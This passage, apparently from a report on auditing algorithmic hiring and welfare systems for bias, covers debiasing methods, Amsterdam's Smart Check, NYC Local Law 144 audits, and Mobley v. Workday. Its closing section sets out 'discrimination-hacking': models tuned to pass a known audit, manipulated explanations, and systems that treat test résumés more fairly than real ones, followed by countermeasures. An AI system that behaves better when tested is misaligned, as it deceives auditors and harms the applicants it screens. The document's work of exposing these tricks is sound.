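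The models lost little general ability. Scores on a standard knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three models and by 3.7 points for the smallest, Gemma-3 12B. A cruder version of the method, which set the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The method works without the applicant's race or sex at decision time, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of most commercial models lack. Karvonen and Marks tested only for differences between Black and white applicants and between male and female applicants, and their prompts generally had no detailed job description. An employer would have to repeat the tests with its own prompt and for other attributes, such as age.

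### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate but make different decisions about individuals, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. For example, the two versions of the hiring model are 81% and 80% accurate against past hires, but their impact ratios are 0.25 and 1. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that alternatives with less disparity exist in nearly all cases, and that businesses should therefore have a duty to look for them. Plaintiffs cannot easily look for them because they have neither the data nor the model.

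*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines how far such a search can go. It proves that when groups differ in how many members have the outcome, equal selection rates conflict with accuracy only above a certain level of accuracy. In the college example, a perfectly accurate selection would pick 336 people from A and 264 from B. The employer could equalise the selection rates by getting 72 of those decisions wrong, for instance by rejecting 72 capable A applicants, which would leave accuracy at 96.4%. Any less accurate selection, such as the employer's at 81%, has an alternative with equal selection rates that is at least as accurate.

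The proof shows that this alternative exists, but not that anyone can build it. Using only certificate and district, the employer can reach just 80% at equal rates. Laufer and colleagues also show that finding the *least* discriminatory model can take an impractical amount of computing, although a firm with full information about its applicants could get as close to that model as it liked.

Developers can search for a fairer model in several ways. Among the lenders Black and colleagues interviewed, the most common is *drop-one* analysis, in which developers remove one input at a time and retrain the model. This would find district in the hiring example, but would fail if the employer also recorded telephone codes that matched the districts, because removing either input would leave the same information in the other. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest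 among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Laufer and colleagues describe a method by Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun for models that add up weighted inputs. An optimisation program looks for the weights with the smallest disparity while holding both error rates within limits. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes searching across types of model as well as within one type, and uses mortgage lending as a case study.

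When developers compare many models and choose the one with the smallest measured gap in selection rates, that measurement tends to understate the true gap. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the test data measure each gap with an independent error of about 2 points. The best-looking model will typically show a gap of 5 points, but its gap among new applicants will still be about 10. Developers therefore need one set of data for training, another for choosing a model and a third for checking the choice.

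Laufer and colleagues used this three-part design on two public datasets. They retrained each type of model on random resamples of the training data, chose the model with the lowest disparity out of 100 and checked it on new data. They defined utility as the share of true positives minus a penalty for false positives.

| | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility (points) | Chosen model also lowest on new data |
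|---|---|---|---|
| Income, decision tree | −4.5 | −1.1 | 73% |
| Income, logistic regression | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Income, random forest | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |
| Credit, decision tree | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1% |
| Credit, logistic regression | −1.4 | −0.6 | 2% |
| Credit, random forest | −0.6 | +0.3 | 1% |

All three reductions in the income data were statistically significant, and for the random forest both disparity and utility improved. None of the changes in the credit data were significant. That dataset is much smaller and its models had little disparity to begin with. Picking one of 100 models at random would find the one with the lowest disparity about 1% of the time, so the search in the credit data did hardly better than chance.

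A firm that searches honestly for a less discriminatory model will therefore often reject one that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues caution against punishing firms for this. They also warn about plaintiffs who design an alternative after seeing how the firm's model treated real applicants. With enough flexibility, a plaintiff can build a rule that has perfect accuracy on the firm's old data and no disparity on the new applicants but is useless for anyone else. Courts have no unused data to check such a rule on. Laufer and colleagues would require an alternative to have a reasonable prospect of being at least as accurate, with significantly less disparity, on future applicants.

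In practice, it is harder to decide how much accuracy a firm should give up for a fairer model. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that some developers rejected any loss, even in the sixth decimal place. But one interviewee pointed out that firms may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. It is hard to see why a firm that accepts such a decline should reject a fairer model over a smaller loss. Business executives usually make the final decision, and they can reject the compliance team's advice and accept the legal risk.

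### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model shows that a correction that works in testing can fail in use. From 2019, the city developed Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reprints an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

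The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
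|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the last measure and non-Dutch applicants by the others. The disparity was larger for people with non-Western nationality, who were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western nationality. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

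Developers then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationality and less to those from people with non-Western nationality. They did the reverse among those that had not warranted it. The model then wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two groups, but the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew. Full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, also fared worse than before, and the city had not tested for bias by parenthood.

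In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, which now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations rose and that the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. By contrast, the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reported that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

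The two accounts of performance conflict, but the bias findings may be compatible. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but chance could easily produce a difference that size (*z* = 1.4). The pilot may therefore have been too small to show whether the bias had reversed.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher cut-off could have fixed this, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Lighthouse Reports also says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications.

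In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The council agreed in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. Smart Check's official entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the system as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot claim that it treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process.

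Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although its own tests had shown that they were biased too. No test can prove that a system does not discriminate, so almost any model would fail the alderman's condition. The city would have had a clearer basis for its decision if it had set a maximum acceptable gap, a minimum number of cases and a comparison with caseworkers before the pilot.

Some opponents would have rejected Smart Check even if it had passed. The city's Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, argued in 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that profiling everyone was disproportionate. Hilde Weerts, the lead researcher on *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to concentrate on preventing fraud. Adjusting the system's error rates would not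 answer these objections, because they concern its purpose.

### Monitoring after deployment

A system that passes its tests can become unfair later without anyone changing it. Earnest's settlement requires a test every year and after certain events, which is a reasonable minimum. The right interval also depends on how many people the system is used to assess. Detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40% takes about 390 applicants from each group, so an employer that gets 100 a month from each would need about four months of data.

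Testing more often brings more false alarms. With twelve monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. The Bonferroni correction would lower the monthly threshold to about 0.4%. The employer could also run a full test on the pooled data at longer intervals, because small persistent gaps will show up only in the pooled figures.

Some events should prompt a new test whatever the calendar says:

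- a new version of the model, including an update by an outside supplier;
- a change to the cut-off, the inputs or a language model's prompt;
- use of the system for a new job, product or region;
- a marked change in who applies, in their scores or in how often staff overrule the system;
- a credible complaint or a finding against a similar system elsewhere.

Changes in the applicant pool, a form of *drift*, can make an unchanged model look better or worse. Suppose the share of group B applicants who live in North rises from 20% to 40%. The original hiring model would then select 20% of B instead of 10%, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, but the model would still reject every qualified applicant from South. The employer should track selection rates within each district as well as overall.

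The relationship between inputs and outcomes can also change. Suppose the underfunded southern college gets its equipment and its graduates start passing the practical test as often as northerners. A model trained on the old results would still score them 0.48 and reject them, so the employer would never collect evidence that the model is wrong. Testing a small random sample of rejected applicants would reveal the change.

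Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a tenant score that ignores housing vouchers. The organisation should record which input or decision each complaint concerns, rerun the case with that input changed and look for other people in the same position. The number of complaints is a poor measure of harm, because applicants rarely see how the system treated anyone else. An applicant from the south who receives only a standard refusal has no reason to suspect that the system rejected them because of their district.

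## Judging an audit report: independence, access and what can be left out

An organisation that commissions an audit usually chooses the auditor, the questions and how much of the result to publish. Readers therefore need to know who did the audit, what the auditor could see and who could have stopped the auditor from publishing.

### Auditors and their access

| Auditor | Usual access | Main weakness |
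|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Data, model and staff | The organisation can keep the results to itself |
| Paid contractor | Whatever the client agrees to | Depends on the client for fees and future work |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Often lacks staff and technical expertise |
| Academic researcher | Public records, queries, or data supplied by agreement | The organisation can refuse or end access |
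| Journalist | Public records, interviews, and leaked or volunteered material | Rarely sees the whole system |

In the hiring example, what an auditor can find depends on the level of access:

- *Published results.* A reader sees selection rates of 40% and 10% but learns nothing about the cause.
- *Queries.* An auditor who can submit invented applicants finds that changing the district reverses the decision, but not how many real applicants this affected.
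- *Data.* With past hires and group membership, the auditor also finds that the managers hired qualified A applicants at twice the rate of qualified B applicants.
- *Model and staff.* An auditor who can question the developers learns why they used past hires as the label and which other models they rejected.

Even a paid auditor may not get deep access, because the employer that hired it has often leased its software from a vendor, which keeps the model and the training data. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) suggest that future laws compromise by giving auditors an interface through which they can run any test without seeing the model's weights. They also want laws to prevent "opinion shopping", in which a client tries different auditors until one gives a favourable verdict.

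### What a reader needs in the report

A reader can check an audit only if the report includes:

- *the decision, the period and the version of the system*;
- *the level of aggregation*, with separate results for each job and employer;
- *missing group data*, including how many people of unknown group the system selected;
- *the number of applicants and selections in each group*, with confidence intervals;
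- *the cut-off that staff used*, and the results at other plausible cut-offs;
- *every test the auditor ran*, including those the system failed, and what the organisation changed afterwards;
- *who paid, what access the auditor had and who could veto publication*.

Failed tests matter because a company could test ten versions of a model, publish the result for the best one and keep using a different one.

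### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

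New York City requires the auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. It does not require audits to cover age or disability. *§ 5-300 Definitions*, in the Rules of the City of New York, excludes auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but it still allows the employer to choose and pay the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

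The law sets no minimum impact ratio. DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that an employer does not have to act on a poor result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

*§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, includes a worked example that shows why a report should give counts. In the table for race, a tool selects 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants (50%), and their impact ratio is 0.97. In the table for race and sex combined, it selects 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women, which together is 172 of 395 (44%), with a ratio of 0.84. The first table has only 13 more Hispanic applicants than the second but 32 more selections, so at least one table must be wrong, an error that a reader could not have found from the ratios alone.

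The example also leaves out 250 people whose sex or race the employer did not know. Black applicants have a published ratio of 0.84, from 170 selections among 390 applicants. If all 250 unknown people were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.27, if it selected them all. If only 38 were Black, in line with the other applicants, it could be between 0.77 and 0.94. (These ranges hold the white selection rate fixed.)

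Publishing the selection rate of the unknown group would narrow the first range. If the tool had selected 120 of the 250, the ratio would lie between 0.63 and 1.10. The law does not require this figure, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that it should. Auditors also cannot use a method such as BISG to estimate the missing data, because DCWP bars inferred group data.

### How a harmful model can get a good ratio

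For the many tools that only produce scores, the law's impact ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, whatever cut-off the employer uses.

The original model in the hiring example would show no bias under this measure. Half of the 2,000 applicants are unqualified and score zero, so the median lies between zero and 0.48, the lowest score of any qualified applicant. All 500 qualified applicants in each group score above the median. The audit would therefore report an impact ratio of 1, although the employer's cut-off of 0.5 produces a ratio of 0.25.

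A second weakness is that employers using the same tool can pool their data, even if they hire for different jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. A first-time user may therefore be relying on an audit that includes none of its own applicants.

Suppose ten employers use the hiring model, each with 1,000 applicants from each group. One uses a cut-off of 0.5 and the other nine use 0.45. Together they select 4,900 of the 10,000 A applicants and 4,600 of the 10,000 B applicants, a ratio of 0.94. The first employer can publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.25. In their pymetrics study, Bommasani and colleagues criticise the city's example for merging data from several employers in this way, and recommend measuring each position separately.

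### What employers published

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires employers to give applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report.

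These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets these criteria. An employer that posted nothing might have no such tool, might consider its tool exempt or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

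The published results may also be skewed toward favorable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fell below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold an unfavorable audit, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit supported by the employer's own audit could cost much more.

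Gerchick and colleagues collected more reports over a longer period, finding 44 by early November 2024. These covered 116 separate audits, 53% of which included at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so this does not necessarily contradict the earlier study. None of the low ratios came from comparisons based on sex alone.

Information that a reader would need was often missing:

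- 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they counted.
- 62% did not identify the job.
- 86% did not give the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if everyone whose group was unknown belonged to the group in question. Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the people whose group was unknown resembled the others, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

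The law also allows invented "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. Some of these audits gave random scores to imaginary applicants, which doesn't show how the tool treats anyone. Gerchick and colleagues also criticise one auditor for declaring that tools "passed" when group data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

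Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register every audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and requiring the agency to keep a public archive.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June of that year. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the companies' bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. All 32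 companies had published an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published none.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline and found that 75% of their test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

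DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations in the Comptroller's report. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells Local Law 144 audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

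Enforcement may now be changing. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to be more aggressive in general under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early in 2026. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on Local Law 144 but requires notices instead of audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). It still lets courts consider whether an employer tested for bias.

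### The vendor-funded audit of pymetrics

Some vendors invite researchers to examine their systems. In 2021, Christo Wilson and colleagues published *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, an audit of pymetrics that the company had funded. Two of the paper's eight authors, Lewis Baker and Frida Polli, also worked on the company's own pooled analysis. Bommasani and colleagues report that the audit covered seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

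Bommasani and colleagues class the audit as static, meaning it could not measure results for real applicants after employers began using the models. A model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and still produce a disparity when a different mix of people applies. Checking the constraint also does not show whether the games predict who will do a job well.

Seven models are also a small sample. In the 2026 study, 10.6% of the positions tested had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Seven positions drawn at random would miss all of these about 46% of the time. The 2021 audit could therefore have been accurate about the models it examined without showing that the whole product was free of disparities.

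The argument for a cooperative audit is that it gives researchers access to a system they could not otherwise examine. Without the company's help, an auditor could not have checked how pymetrics trained its models. But the company paid for the audit, so readers have reason to ask who chose the seven models and the questions, even though the payment does not make the findings wrong.

Although pymetrics could not veto their findings, Bommasani and colleagues had to keep company information confidential, and their access to the data ended in December 2025. They fear their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. The European Union already requires this of very large online platforms.

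### Mobley v. Workday

When a company does not publish its tests, rejected applicants may try to obtain them in court. Derek Mobley says companies using Workday's screening software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

Because Workday was not the employer, the plaintiffs first had to explain why employment law applied to it. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court rejected their claim that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' *agent*, because the customers had plausibly given it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing applicants. The plaintiffs still have to prove this.

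In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on age discrimination, which allows other people with similar claims to join. On 6 March 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Workday had cited two federal appeals courts that held the opposite. Lin dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them (HR Dive, 2026).

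The amended complaint alleges that Workday's tools discriminated by proxy because they took account of employment gaps, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, which are common among people with conditions such as cancer. Workday denies discriminating and says its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics", though that would not rule out the use of a proxy.

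On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided what evidence Workday had to hand over. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe three main rulings:

- *Bias tests.* Workday could withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege. It had told the court that its lawyers curated the data, that the purpose was legal advice and not business, and that it had not given the data to a regulator.
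- *Customers' applicant data.* Workday did not have to produce these, because it had no legal right to obtain them from its customers on demand.
- *Workday's own workforce reports.* Workday had to produce these. It uses the same tools in its own hiring, so the reports could show whether it knew of possible disparities.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by stating in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias. Beeler disagreed, because Workday had said only that the tests existed, and had done so outside the lawsuit.

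Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing. The argument for legal privilege is that companies will look harder for problems if their findings cannot be used against them. An employer that expects every bad result to reach a plaintiff may skip testing or run only tests it is confident of passing. Applicants rejected by the system might then be worse off than if the employer had tested privately and fixed the fault.

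Privilege, however, keeps the most useful evidence from the people it concerns. A company can tell customers that it tests for bias while refusing to tell applicants what it found. Privilege does not prevent the plaintiffs from running their own tests, but they need applicant data to do so. Some of the customers they had asked told them to get the data from Workday, even though the court had just said that Workday did not control it. Beeler encouraged the parties to find a solution together.

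The argument for privilege is strongest for early tests that help a company find and fix faults, and much weaker for a final check on a system already making decisions about people. A law could protect early tests and still require companies to publish final checks in enough detail for readers to verify them. Publication also helps the company, which cannot easily ask a court to give it credit for tests it keeps secret.

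### Systems tuned to pass a known test

Even a published audit can mislead if the company or the auditor chose the data or the model because it gave a good result. Gerchick and colleagues call this "discrimination-hacking".

Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 50% for group A and 38% for group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.76. If 200 people from each group apply every month, the measured ratio will exceed 0.8 by chance in about a third of months. Over a year, it will almost certainly exceed 0.8 in at least one month. Under Local Law 144, an employer can limit an audit to a particular period, and DCWP asks only that the audit explain why.

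Developers can also tune the model itself. If they know an audit compares groups at the median score, they can adjust scores near the median until the groups match there. The top of the ranking, where recruiters choose people to interview, can stay as unequal as before.

Developers could manipulate explanations in a similar way. Some feature-attribution methods rely on scores for impossible applicants, such as someone with a northern address and a southern telephone code. Developers could add a rule that recognises these applicants and scores them on qualifications alone. The explanation would then give district too little weight, because much of it would come from scores that no real applicant receives. A system could also treat obvious test résumés more fairly than ordinary ones.

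Several precautions make such tuning harder:

- The auditor fixes the period, cut-offs and tests before seeing any results, and then reports them all.
- The auditor measures disparities across the whole range of scores.
- The auditor uses new test cases each time, resembling real applications, and does not show them to the developers in advance.
- The auditor reruns a random sample of past applications through the model supplied for the audit and compares the scores with those in the company's logs. A mismatch may mean that the company supplied a different model.
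- The company pays outsiders who find and report bias, as software firms pay people who report security flaws.

The comparison with logs requires access to both the records and the model, and it works only if the company cannot alter the records first. An auditor who can only send queries cannot rule out special treatment of test cases, because they never see how the system handles other cases.
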